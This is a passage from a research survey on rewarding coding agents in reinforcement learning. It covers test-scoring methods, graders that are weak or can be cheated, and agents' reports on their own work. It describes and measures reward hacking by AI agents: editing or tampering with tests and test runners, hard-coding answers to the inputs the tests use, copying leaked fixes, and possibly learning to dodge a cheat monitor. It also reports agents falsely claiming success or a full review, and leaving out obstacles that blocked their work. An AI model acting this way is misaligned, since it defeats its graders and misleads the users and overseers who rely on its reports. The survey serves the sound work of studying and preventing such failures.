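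The verification score brought most of the gain in precision, nearly ten points, but raised pass@1 by only 1.1 points, or about three of the 270 tasks. Even the full method leads the outcome-only model by only about nine tasks, and part of that lead could be luck. Large improvements in a model's tests can evidently bring small improvements in its code. Chen and colleagues found much the same when they changed how often models wrote tests.

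Rewarding tests more heavily can make the code worse. When Mohsin and colleagues gave correctness less weight relative to verification, precision rose to 43.2% but pass@1 fell to 38.9%, below the outcome-only model's score.

Without the faulty variants, the model reached only 38.1% pass@1 and 29.5% precision, so its tests were hardly better than the outcome-only model's. The variants also had to be hard to catch. A model trained only on variants generated by rules learned to catch all of them on every training task, but its tests caught only 66% of a fresh set of variants on new tasks. A model also trained on variants from Claude Opus 4.8 caught every variant on only 88% of training tasks, but its tests caught 85% of the fresh set.

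The main version does not directly penalize an assertion for rejecting a correct alternative fix, which could encourage tests that accept only one solution. With such a penalty added, the tests accepted 84% of correct alternatives, up from 78%, with almost no change in pass@1.

These results all come from one fairly weak model family. On SWE-Bench Pro, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 from 15.7% to 20.2% but raised precision only from 21.0% to 24.7%. A leading model writes fewer wrong fixes, and its mistakes are probably subtler, so it could gain more or less from the same reward.

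### Three other ways to score a test

Three earlier methods reward tests on contest-style problems, where programs are short and trusted solutions or tests already exist. *ReVeal* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to alternate between writing code and testing it. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes CURE, which trains one model to do both by running many of its programs against many of its tests. *Learning to Generate Unit Test via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and Lee, 2026) describes UTRL, which trains two models against each other.

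Scoring the same tests under each rule shows how the rules differ. Suppose there are three programs for the page counter: a correct one that rounds up, one that drops the remainder and one that rounds to the nearest page. The table shows the part of each reward that scores a single test.

| Test | Effect | ReVeal | CURE | UTRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 results give 2 pages | Accepts all three programs | 1 | 0 | 0 |
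| 25 results give 3 pages | Rejects one wrong program | 1 | 1 | ⅓ |
| 21 results give 3 pages | Rejects both wrong programs | 1 | 2 | ⅔ |
| 25 results give 4 pages | Rejects all three programs | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 21 results give 2 pages | Accepts only the wrong programs | 0 | −2 | 0 |

#### ReVeal: tests that agree with a reference solution

ReVeal's verification reward is the share of the model's tests that a reference solution passes. The easy test in the first row therefore counts as much as the one that catches both wrong programs. A model could get the full reward by copying the examples from the problem statement.

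A second reward counteracts this. Each time the model revises its program, the revision and the tests written just before it receive a reward equal to the change in the share of official tests passed. A test that exposes a fault and leads to a better program therefore receives a larger reward than one that changes nothing. The code never receives the verification reward, so training doesn't encourage the model to write programs that make testing look successful.

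Jin and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model with up to three rounds of writing and testing. It solved 38.7% of LiveCodeBench problems when allowed 25 rounds, compared with 32.8% for a model trained to answer in a single attempt. During training, the share of its tests with a correct expected output rose from about 50% to nearly 88%. This may be because the tests became easier rather than better, and roughly one in eight was still wrong. In training, the harness runs only the tests that the reference solution passes, but in use there is no reference solution, so wrong tests run too.

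They also compared the rewards separately. The table gives the percentage of problems solved after the first program and after eight rounds.

| Rewards in training | LiveCodeBench, first | Eight rounds | CodeContests, first | Eight rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 32.7 | 36.1 | 20.0 | 27.4 |
| Outcome and valid tests | 32.3 | 36.8 | 17.3 | 27.8 |
| Outcome and improved code | 30.7 | 38.0 | 17.2 | 28.2 |
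| All three | 34.8 | 37.7 | 22.3 | 30.4 |

Rewarding only the validity of tests added less than a point to the final scores. Rewarding improvements in the code added more on both benchmarks, and on LiveCodeBench the model trained this way scored slightly higher than the one trained with all three rewards. Rewarding useful tests therefore seems to matter more than rewarding merely correct ones. The outcome-only model also did well compared with the untrained model, which solved only 31.8% of LiveCodeBench after eight rounds of the same loop. With the full reward, revision stopped breaking programs that already worked, which had happened to 1.3% of them on LiveCodeBench and 2.4% on CodeContests with the outcome reward alone.

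#### CURE: tests that separate right programs from wrong ones

For each problem, a model trained with CURE writes 16 programs and 16 tests. Ground-truth tests that come with the problem determine which programs are correct, and each program's reward is the number of those tests it passes. The reward for a generated test has two cases:

- if the test accepts every correct program, its reward is the number of wrong programs it rejects
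- if it rejects any correct program, its reward is minus the number of wrong programs it accepts

CURE needs no reference solution, but it still depends on trusted tests. The survey *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) also notes that a method can have reference supervision without using reference code.

Training two Qwen2.5 models this way also improved their tests far more than their code. Averaged over five benchmarks, the share of correct tests rose by 37.8 percentage points and the share of correct programs by 5.3. When the models wrote 16 programs and chose the one that passed the most of their own 16 tests, accuracy rose by 9.0 points.

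Wang and colleagues also trained a version with rewards for the code alone, and its tests did not become more accurate. Mohsin and colleagues' result looks more favorable to outcome rewards, and the setting explains much of the difference. Their model wrote tests while working on the fix, whereas in CURE the model writes a program without testing it first, so a code-only reward has no tests to reinforce.

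They also tried a simpler reward, which gave 1 to any test that all the correct programs passed. Like ReVeal's verification reward, it favours permissive tests. Wrong programs passed 42.2% of the valid tests that the resulting model wrote, compared with 36.5% for the model trained with the full rule.

The full rule can still fail to penalise a bad test, or even reward one. In the table above, it gives 0 both to a harmless easy test and to a false one that rejects everything, so it doesn't train the model to prefer the easy one. If all 16 programs are wrong, there is no correct program to show that a test is false, and a test that rejects everything could earn the highest reward unless training skips such problems. Weak ground-truth tests can also label a wrong program as correct, and the rule then penalises a test that catches it.

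#### UTRL: a test writer against a code writer

UTRL trains one model to write tests and another to write code. The test model produces about 12 tests for a problem, and the harness discards as invalid any that the reference solution fails. Most of the test model's reward (85%) is the share of the code model's programs that fail at least one valid test. The other 15% depends on how many of its tests were valid. UTRL then trains the code model to pass the valid tests. As the code model's programs improve, the test model has to find subtler faults.

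Lee and colleagues used the tests to choose among 32 programs written by Qwen3-8B. With tests from an untrained 4-billion-parameter model, the chosen program was correct for 9.8% of problems. UTRL training raised this to 14.9%, more than the 13.3% with tests from GPT-4.1, a much larger model. The code writer solved 15.3% of problems in one attempt, almost as many as a model trained on human-made tests (15.9%). A third round of training the test writer, however, brought no notable improvement.

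Lee and colleagues' ablations show two ways a test reward can go wrong. Without the reward for validity, more than half of the tests had wrong expected outputs, because the harness discarded invalid tests without penalizing the model. When the validity reward was the percentage of tests that were valid, the model wrote only a few trivial tests. They fixed this by dividing the number of valid tests by at least 12, so a single easy test earns only a twelfth of the validity reward. Even with the final reward, 43% of the tests were invalid in one evaluation.

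*Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes another problem that using two models avoids. If one model writes both the code and the tests, and can see the code while writing the tests, it can write trivial tests that its code passes. The reward for passing then makes up for any penalty for weak testing. Code-A1 uses separate models for the two roles, as UTRL does, and also lets the test writer read the code so that it can target particular faults.

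Some contest problems have several correct answers, and separate models don't help when the reference solution gives only one of them. UTRL treats a test as valid if the reference solution passes it, so a test that accepts only that answer would earn a reward for each correct program it rejects. CURE would penalise that test if another correct program in the batch gave a different answer and the ground-truth tests accepted both.

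## Training tests that are weak or can be cheated

Every reward described so far relies on a grader, and training reinforces whatever the grader accepts, even when the grader is wrong. A weak test rewards wrong code, an overly strict test penalizes correct code, and a test that the model can see or edit rewards passing it by any means. These faults change the code a model writes and probably also whether it learns to check that code.

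### From a faulty test to a habit

Suppose eight attempts at the page-count bug produce three functions that correctly round up, three that add one, and two that still drop the remainder. The table shows the average advantage of each kind of attempt under three graders, without dividing by the standard deviation.

| Grader | Rounds up (correct) | Adds one | Drops the remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
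| Sound: tests both 20 and 25 results | +0.63 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| Weak: tests only 25 results | +0.25 | +0.25 | −0.75 |
| Over-strict: sound, but also requires a function name that the task never mentions | +0.21 | −0.13 | −0.13 |

With the weak grader, training reinforces adding one as much as rounding up. The third row shows the case where one of the three correct attempts happens to use the required name. That attempt gets +0.88, while the other two get −0.13, the same as the wrong attempts.

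The weak grader also gives no extra reward for catching this mistake. An agent that makes the mistake, runs the existing tests and repairs its code gets a reward of 1, but so does an agent that makes it and submits without checking. For mistakes the grader doesn't detect, attempts with and without a check pass equally often, so even a small penalty for effort would teach the agent to stop checking. An over-strict grader can instead penalize an agent whose own test gave the right answer.

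An agent can also cheat by exploiting tests that it can read or edit, copying a published fix, or changing the program that runs the tests. Training reinforces cheating most on hard tasks, where honest attempts rarely pass. If seven honest attempts fail and one cheat passes, a method that divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards gives the cheat an advantage of about +2.6 and each honest attempt a negative one.

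### Wrong code in real training data

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) measured how often tests had accepted wrong code in data that developers used for training. The largest check covered 873 attempts from the set used to train SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding agent. The developers had kept these attempts because they passed their tests, and the model learned by imitating them. The tests were therefore used to select training examples, not to supply a reward during reinforcement learning.

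Rajan ran each attempt's code alongside the reference fix. In 19.4% of cases the two gave different answers on an input that the task described. Many of these differences were harmless, such as a different order or format, and in 15 cases the agent had followed the task more closely than the reference fix did. A language model reviewed the differences and judged 6.9% of the 873 attempts to be wrong. Combining its verdicts with a second model's gives a figure between 6.4% and 10.5%, depending on the method, and no person checked the verdicts.

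Some of the wrong fixes were written to fit the tests. One made an exception for the exact path the test used. Another recognised the random numbers the test would generate and returned answers from a stored table. Others had ordinary errors that the tests missed, including one that left a login service without two of its security checks.

The rate was 5.4% in a second training set, R2E-Gym, and 2.3% in a sample of NVIDIA's Open-SWE-Traces. Even the lowest rate could matter because a model is trained on thousands of such examples, but Rajan did not test this by training models on cleaned and uncleaned data.

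### Cheating before the defences

The developers of *LEGO-RL* list six ways in which their reward went wrong before they added defences. They measured four of them:

| Problem | Rate before defences | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads the repository's history | 4.6–20.5% | Hide the history until grading |
| The agent edits test files | 2.4–19.4% | Withhold the tests and undo the edits |
| The agent downloads the reference fix | 1.9% | Block network access from outside the agent's control |
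| The grader itself applies the reference fix | 2.5% of inspected tasks | Remove the task |

The last figure counts faulty tasks. The developers don't say whether the first three count attempts or tasks, or what the ranges span, so readers can't add them up or compare them directly with rates from elsewhere. The developers also label all three as shortcuts, but good programmers read a project's history and add tests too, so some of these agents may have been working honestly.

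If the grader installs the correct fix before running the tests, almost any submission passes, so the model usually learns nothing from that group of attempts. But if training also penalised effort, it would favour the attempts that did the least work.

The other two problems were incompletely built repositories and graders that needed network access. Either can give a correct attempt a reward of 0 for reasons unrelated to its code.

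### What hidden tests leave open

Hiding tests, as RLEF does with its private tests, stops an agent from copying the expected answers, and restoring the test files stops it from weakening the tests. But the agent may still find the fix elsewhere, and hiding a weak test doesn't make it stricter.

*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes in detail what agents do after developers have closed the obvious loopholes. The team had already removed later changes from the repositories' histories and blocked network access for tasks that didn't need it. An automated review then checked training-task attempts by Qwen-Turbo, one of the team's models, for suspicious behaviour.

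| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Share of those that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 100% | 60.0% |
| Fits the code to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Searches the repository's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Tampers with the program that runs the tests | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Looks up a fix elsewhere | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieves a ready-made solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| Tampers with the tests | 3.7% | 47.3% |

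The team takes the low pass rates for tampering and fitting as a sign that its precautions had reduced the benefit of cheating. That may be right, but agents may also cheat more on hard tasks, which they would have failed anyway. Checking whether cheating still helped would require comparing cheating and honest attempts at the same task. And about half of the attempts in which agents fitted their code to visible tests passed, which would have earned the full reward.

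Fitting code to tests is also hard to identify. *Countdown-Code* (2026) points out that code that passes the visible tests and fails the hidden ones isn't necessarily cheating. The model may have deliberately handled only the tested inputs, or it may have overlooked the empty list by mistake. *Countdown-Code* therefore uses a second model to read the code and decide which happened. The reward is the same in both cases, and adding a test with an empty list would fix either one.

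The Qwen team added a monitor during reinforcement learning to catch the remaining cheats. It checked the commands, network requests and edits in each attempt against a list of suspicious patterns and penalised matches. The team regularly reviewed new attempts and extended the list. The table compares training with and without the monitor. "Unflagged" means the attempt passed the tests and the monitor found nothing suspicious.

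| Benchmark | Passed, no monitor | Passed, monitor | Unflagged, no monitor | Unflagged, monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 77.8% | 65.7% | 36.5% | 65.0% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 74.5% | 67.2% | 50.7% | 66.3% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 54.0% | 50.4% | 33.4% | 50.3% |

The model trained with the monitor had lower test pass rates on all three benchmarks than the model trained without it. But on SWE-bench Verified, more than half of the unmonitored model's successes were flagged as suspicious. Late in its training, its pass rate stayed high while its unflagged successes fell sharply. A rising score on hidden tests therefore does not by itself show that an agent has become better at programming or at checking its own code.

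The drop in flagged successes, from an average of 28.57% to 0.56%, probably overstates the improvement. The same monitor set the penalties and counted the cheats, so the model could have learned to avoid just the patterns the monitor flags. The rise in unflagged successes is more convincing because those attempts still had to pass the tests. However, some could contain cheats that the monitor missed.

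### Fewer tasks with better tests

*CodeMidas* tested whether cleaning up the training tasks helps. It trained one copy of its model on 5,545 cleaned and filtered tasks and another on about 8,000 that had not been cleaned or filtered.

The tests for each filtered task had to fail in two fresh copies of the starting project and pass in four copies that contained the reference solution. These repeated runs removed tests with unstable results. An agent then tried to find leaked solutions. Another agent attempted the task four times, and a reviewer looked for wrong solutions that passed and correct ones that failed. Finally, the developers dropped any task that a strong model always solved or never solved.

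| Evaluation | Lead of the filtered tasks |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 0.59 points |
| DeepSWE | 4.59 points |
| CodeMidas's own validation tasks | 4.49 points |

Training on a random subset of 3,000 filtered tasks also led to higher scores than training on the unfiltered 8,000 in all three evaluations. Even 1,000 filtered tasks led to scores about half a point higher on DeepSWE and about one point higher on the validation tasks.

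The improvement can't all be attributed to better tests, because the last filter selects tasks of suitable difficulty, and LEGO-RL's experiment showed that this alone can decide whether a model improves. The validation tasks also came from the same pipeline as the filtered set, and a lead of 0.59 points on SWE-bench Pro is too small to mean much. Unfiltered tasks also helped, raising the score on DeepSWE from 10.0% to about 17.1%, roughly three-fifths of the improvement from the filtered tasks.

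The Qwen team's own filter targeted the tests more narrowly, using an agent to judge whether each task's instructions were clear and whether its tests matched them. Some tests checked behaviour unrelated to the task, and others required the original programmer's spelling mistakes. Training on the tasks that passed improved results on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro but not on SWE-bench Verified. The team also found that tasks that were never solved were much more often faulty. Filtering tasks by difficulty or by test quality therefore changes both, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

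There is some evidence that weak tests do little damage. Rajan cites a preregistered experiment with GRPO on MBPP's short problems, where leaky tests changed the score on new problems by only 0.20 points. The result may not apply to agents that work on whole repositories, because short functions leave less room for subtle errors.

### Scoring work without running it

Another way to handle unreliable tests is to add a second source of feedback. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict from an agent's whole session whether the fix was correct. Its score is the probability of answering "yes" rather than "no", so unlike a test, it can distinguish between two attempts that both pass or both fail.

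They used the score together with the test result:

| Result of the attempt | Reward |
|---|---|
| Passes the tests | 1 + score |
| Finishes but fails the tests | score |
| Doesn't finish | −0.5 + score |

The score lies between 0 and 1, so an attempt that passes the tests never gets a lower reward than one that fails. The score matters most when every attempt passes or every attempt fails, because the tests alone then give no signal.

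With this combined reward, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% when trained on test results alone. The 15-task difference could be partly luck, but the combined reward also led by 1.5 to 2.5 points on four other benchmarks. On those four, training on the scorer alone worked about as well as training on test results alone. On SWE-bench Verified, training on the scorer alone improved the model faster early on but gave weaker results later.

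Two early versions of the scorer did about equally well at choosing the best of many attempts, which is how developers often judge a scorer. They raised the solved rate by 4.7 and 4.5 points. Training with the first as the reward went smoothly, but training with the second became unstable and finally collapsed.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Two of four attempts are correct, and the two scorers give them these scores:

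| Attempt | First scorer | Advantage | Second scorer | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.9 | +0.40 | 0.9 | +0.23 |
| Correct | 0.8 | +0.30 | 0.3 | −0.38 |
| Wrong | 0.2 | −0.30 | 0.8 | +0.13 |
| Wrong | 0.1 | −0.40 | 0.7 | +0.03 |

Both scorers give a correct attempt the highest score, so they look equally good if only the top choice is checked. But when the scores are used as rewards, every attempt's score affects training, and the second scorer's scores discourage a correct attempt and reinforce both wrong ones.

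Shum and colleagues propose two further measures. The first, AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct attempt scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 1 for the first scorer in the example and 0.5, no better than guessing, for the second. The AUCs of their real scorers differed by 0.095. The second measure is calibration, or how closely scores match the actual share of correct attempts. For example, about 90% of the attempts that score 0.9 should be correct. The better scorer's calibration error was a third of the other's. They didn't vary the two properties separately, so it isn't clear which caused the collapse.

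A learned scorer still depends partly on tests. Shum and colleagues labelled their training examples by running fail-to-pass tests, so the scorer can learn any consistent error in those tests. The scorer also takes a record of everything the agent did as input, so an agent might be able to raise its score by looking careful, though Shum and colleagues did not test for this.

### Does a cheating model stop testing?

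In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) provide the best recent evidence on how cheating spreads. They trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b with reinforcement learning on coding tasks where cheating could earn the reward. Then they gave it new tasks from ImpossibleBench, whose tests contradict the instructions, so an agent can pass only by cheating or special-casing the test. The model's cheating rate rose from 3% to 38% on the version built from short contest problems, but only slightly on the version built from GitHub issues.

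They also trained versions of the model to follow written rules, including one never to game an evaluation. These versions still learned to cheat on coding tasks, even when the training continued to reward them for following the rules. But on short writing tasks quite unlike the training, they cheated less than the original model did after the same training. Whether a model cheats on a new task seems to depend partly on how similar the task is to those where cheating was rewarded.

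An impossible task effectively tests verification, because an agent that compares the code with the instructions should notice that the test is wrong and can say so. After training, gpt-oss-20b more often produced whatever the test required. But Khursheed and colleagues measured cheating and did not count how often the model tested its code on ordinary tasks, so we don't know whether cheating and testing affect each other.

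Weak training tests could increase the number of times an agent runs tests. An agent that fits its code to a visible test benefits from running that test repeatedly, but benefits less from trying inputs that the test leaves out. To measure the effect of weak graders, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same tasks, one with sound graders and one with weak ones, then compare how many planted bugs each copy's own tests catch.

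### How far better environments can go

Many developers would reply that these problems come from bad environments, and that fixing the environments removes most of them. The evidence largely supports this view for cheats that depend on access to an answer. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi's report on its current models, describes an agent whose only job was to find ways to cheat in the training environments. Xiaomi fixed what the agent found and ran it again, over several rounds, until it found nothing. The company also created training examples in which the model recognises that it has started to cheat and returns to the task.

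During training, another model compared the attempts in each group that had both passes and failures. If it confirmed that an attempt had relied on a leaked or outside answer, the developers changed that attempt's reward to 0 before calculating the advantages. For example, if four of eight attempts pass, each of the four gets an advantage of +0.5. If one of them is a confirmed cheat, the average reward falls to 0.375, the cheat gets −0.375 and the other three get +0.625. Confirmed cheating stayed below 2% of attempts throughout, but that figure excludes any cheats the model missed.

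Some recent benchmarks are also hard to cheat. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 5.5 attack the tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.1 and found only 2 of 62 that accepted a false solution. The share of tasks open to attack also doesn't show how often agents usually pass with wrong solutions. On DeepSWE, 9 of 112 tasks were open to attack, but of the 1,344 solutions from five leading models that passed the tests, Rajan confirmed only 12 as wrong. Both counts are lower bounds.

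Weak tests are much harder to eliminate. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or removing 480 of its 731 tasks. Rajan still found tests that accepted a false solution in 23 of 100 tasks sampled from the new version. One such solution was a table of answers to the 16 queries the tests used.

The same tests can also look weaker when a stronger model attacks them. On 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4 found code that passed the tests but behaved differently from the reference fix in 22.4%, and the newer Sonnet 5.5 did so in 57.8%. Both models could see part of the reference fix, and some of the differences may be legitimate alternatives. Counting only differences on inputs that the task described, the rates were 8.2% and 21.8%. These results support the Qwen team's view that developers have to keep improving the grader as the model improves.

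Adding tests automatically can introduce new faults. When Rajan had a model write tests to close the gaps, 61.9% of the tests that gave a clear result rejected the reference fix. Requiring each new test to accept the reference fix and reject the wrong code solves much of this problem. With that requirement, Rajan obtained a working test for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in the SWE-agent-LM data.

More tests don't always help the agent. *SpecBench* (2026) gave agents richer visible tests, including some that combined several features, and measured the gap between their results on visible and hidden tests. The gap did not consistently shrink. The extra tests helped when the agent could already write the code but didn't know what was missing, and could backfire when the combined features were too hard for it. These agents used the tests while they worked, so the result is weaker evidence about hidden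 tests used only as a reward.

In Xiaomi's training, a model also learned to fit its code to hidden tests without having seen them. When trained on test results without the comparing model, it increasingly added code for situations a test might include, hid errors instead of reporting them and relaxed input checks. Each of these makes a pass more likely when the agent doesn't know what the hidden tests cover, and each can hide a fault that the agent's own tests would otherwise reveal. With the comparing model, which also favoured precise and limited changes, the trained model tended to write smaller fixes that stayed within the task.

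For some of the easier tasks, Xiaomi goes further and includes the agent's conduct in the reward:

reward = test result × quality of the solution × quality of the agent's behaviour

The last factor covers how the agent gathered evidence and checked its changes. A failed attempt still earns 0, but one that passes after careful checking earns more than one that passes by luck, even when the whole group passes. *MiMo-V2.6* doesn't report how this factor alone affected the agent's testing.

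## Stopping without a check and claiming success

An agent finishes a task by deciding to stop and then writing a closing message. Most graders run the final code and don't evaluate either one. An agent can therefore stop without an adequate check, or claim that something works or passed its tests when the agent's own record doesn't show it. These two failures often occur together, but either can occur alone.

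Suppose an agent adds one to the page count, runs nothing and writes, "I haven't tested this." It has stopped too soon but reported honestly. If it rounds up, runs nothing and writes, "All tests pass," its report is false even though the code is correct and the tests would have passed. If it tries 25 results and then writes that page counts are now correct, it has run a check, but one too narrow to support that claim.

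### Stopping too soon

Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Marathon*, tested 13 combinations of model and harness on 20 tasks that would take a human expert 40 to 400 hours, such as writing a C compiler from scratch. No combination solved more than 30%. They name poor self-verification and premature termination among the common causes of failure. But these were the main cause in only 61 of the 526 failures they classified, which came from ten of the tasks:

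| Main cause | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The code doesn't work | 219 | 41.6% |
| The agent ran out of time | 165 | 31.4% |
| The agent tried to cheat the grader | 81 | 15.4% |
| The agent chose to stop early | 40 | 7.6% |
| The agent's own checks were inadequate | 21 | 4.0% |

These shares probably understate the role of weak checking, because each failure is assigned only one main cause and any sign of cheating takes precedence. A separate label, for any weakness in the agent's testing, probably overstates it. GPT-5.5, which read the attempts, applied that label to 524 of the 526. The agent could have tested more in almost any failed attempt, so the label doesn't help to explain why the attempts failed.

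Two attempts by Claude Opus 4.7 show how the last two causes differ. In the compiler task, the agent submitted its work as final after seeing 778 of 780 visible tests pass. It already knew about the two failures, so it needed to keep working rather than check again. In the other task, the agent had to complete an interpreter for WebAssembly, a low-level program format. It ran its own test loop and counted 34,212 passes and no failures. The official tests were stricter and included cases that the agent's loop had silently accepted, so a better check could have exposed the fault in the interpreter.

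The incentive to fix those last two compiler tests depends on how the reward is calculated. If the reward is the share of tests passed, fixing them adds less than 0.003, so even a small penalty for effort would favour stopping. If only a complete solution is rewarded, fixing them can raise the reward from 0 to 1, but an agent that can't fix them gets 0, the same as if it had given up hours earlier.

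Tight turn limits during training may also teach agents to stop too soon. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) cites controlled studies in which agents trained on short interactions stopped early even when they had more turns available. Some systems don't let the agent decide when to stop. In *ExecCritic*, for example, the session ends as soon as the code passes a fixed test.

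### What the reward teaches about the closing message

Suppose an agent changes the page counter and runs nothing. It can admit that it ran nothing or claim that all tests pass. The table shows its reward under three designs. The third subtracts 0.5, a number made up for this example, for a claim that the command log shows to be false.

| Code | Closing report | Reward for the code alone | Reward from a judge that reads only the report | Reward for the code, with the report checked against the log |
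|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | True: "I ran no tests" | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Correct | False: "All tests pass" | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Incorrect | True: "I ran no tests" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Incorrect | False: "All tests pass" | 0 | 1 | −0.5 |

A reward based only on the code can still reinforce a false claim of testing when an untested attempt happens to be correct. Over many attempts this effect should cancel out, because an honest message after an equally lucky attempt gets the same advantage. The reward therefore doesn't favour false claims, but it also doesn't protect honest reporting if another part of training weakens it.

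If a judge reads only the model's report, a false claim of success gets the same reward as a true one, and the model can skip the work of testing. This incentive matters most on tasks the model can't solve. Suppose all eight attempts at a task fail, and four claim success while four admit that they ran no tests. If the reward depends only on the code, every attempt gets 0 and the model learns nothing from the group. With the judge's rewards, the false claims get an advantage of +0.5 and the admissions get −0.5, where the advantage is the reward minus the group mean, not divided by the standard deviation. Checking the reports against the log reverses the signs, giving the false claims −0.25 and the admissions +0.25.

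A judge's scores have also encouraged unsupported claims of success outside programming. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a language model judged written answers against a list of criteria. During reinforcement learning, one version of the trained model increasingly claimed that its answers met the criteria, even when the requested derivation or explanation was missing, and the judge sometimes gave these answers high scores. To measure the effect, the researchers regraded the answers with a prompt that gave no credit for the claims alone and required the judge to quote supporting text.

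A judge that sees more of an agent's work may still miss false claims of success. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) tested whether language models could spot agents that claimed success after failing. On one benchmark, no combination of five judges and five prompting methods reached an AUC above 0.65, where 0.5 is chance. On another benchmark's records of agents' software calls, the judges reached only 0.54. They relied on confident closing language in the first benchmark and on the amount of activity in the second. A coding agent trained with such a judge could raise its score by sounding sure or by running more commands, even if those commands tested nothing.

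### How reports compare with the record

False or unsupported claims are common in ordinary use. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He et al., 2026) compared 435 reports from real coding sessions with the conversation and tool records that preceded them. Of these reports, 37.24% contained at least one such claim. The sessions came from developers who had chosen to publish their logs, so the rate may differ in private company projects.

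Yang and colleagues collected 339 false claims that agents withdrew or corrected after a user challenged them. Most of these, 235, overstated what the work had achieved. Only 34 misstated what the agent had done or what a check had found, a group that includes invented test runs. Invented tests may be more common than this sample suggests, because a user is more likely to notice a broken feature than a test that never ran.

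Overstated claims are often based on a check that the agent did run. One agent tested a rebuilt plugin in isolation, with a stand-in for the program that would load it. The test finished in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that startup would no longer hang. The user tried it immediately, and it hung. Another agent filtered a code checker's output down to one line, which listed 236 files checked and no fixes applied. The agent reported, "All clean," although that line didn't show whether the checker had found errors.

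In *AgentSWE* (2026), coding agents build or improve other agents, and they sometimes submitted code they had never run in its final form. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its finished program produced the required output in both development cases, but the submitted file differed from every version it had run. This can happen when an agent edits the code after its last test. In CodeMidas, agents averaged less than one check after the last edit on SWE-bench Pro, so some of those attempts must also have ended with the final code unchecked.

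*AgentSWE* also suggests that admissions of failure are more reliable than claims of success. In the tasks where agents built or optimised another agent, nine reports conflicted with the record, and all nine claimed that the work was complete. None of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion conflicted with the record.

Smyth and colleagues examined models' reports on long reviews that were tedious but possible to complete. Twelve models had to review collections of files, including code for a payments service and a set of mathematical proofs. Each collection contained planted defects and fit within every model's context window. A file counted as opened if at least one line unique to it appeared in the model's tool results.

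| Result of the run | Share of 1,140 runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Skipped files and said so | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Skipped files without mentioning it | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Skipped files but claimed a full review | 35.9% | 58.2% |

Of the incomplete reviews, 80.4% were misleading because they claimed full coverage or didn't mention the gap. The rate ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro attempted only two of the five reviews, skipped files in all 40 runs and was misleading in 34 of them. The agents that admitted to gaps missed the most defects, but their users knew that the review was incomplete.

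In a separate experiment, Smyth and colleagues required six of the models to delegate part of the review to helper agents. The models then opened every file in more of their reviews, but in 83% to 100% of the reviews that were still incomplete, they didn't disclose this.

These rates come from tasks designed to be laborious to complete, because simpler collections of files didn't reliably produce false claims. False claims were much rarer on small coding tasks. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) tested agents in small repositories, each containing a shortcut that looked like a finished solution. Over 12 runs, most of the 14 agents never took the shortcut and then reported the job as done, while Codex and Gemini CLI did so twice. Neither set of tasks measures how often this happens in everyday programming, but together they suggest that false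 claims increase when honest completion takes more work.

Deciding what counts as a false claim also takes judgment. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a comparison of four coding agents, confirmed 13 of the 15 messages it had provisionally marked as over-claims. In one confirmed case, Codex said it had implemented both functions, then admitted that its own tests had failed because a package was missing. Its code passed none of the hidden tests. Another reader might not have counted this message as an over-claim, because it disclosed the failed tests.

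It isn't clear whether coding agents' self-reporting is getting worse. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) finds that, across 20,574 real sessions, problems became less frequent over time, but inaccurate self-reporting made up a growing share of them. That share can grow even while false reports become less frequent. For example, if all problems fall by half and false reports fall by only a quarter, the share of false reports rises by half.

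### Obstacles that go unmentioned

Developers now measure these failures before releasing a model. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic scores the Claude 5 models on "false completion claims" in their system cards, and acknowledges that Opus 5 can pass on claims from helper agents without verifying them. In its card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI lists overclaiming success among the misaligned behaviours it found in coding traffic. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes separate tests for deception about coding and for a broken search tool. OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra deceived users much less than before, but cautioned that the measure covered only one aspect of honesty.

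OpenAI's next models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, according to *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026). But in two tests, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Instructions added in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on what the company calls "Blocker Deception".

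The effect of the instructions suggests the models can often report an obstacle but don't always do so by default. Developers who use the models in another harness may need to add similar instructions.

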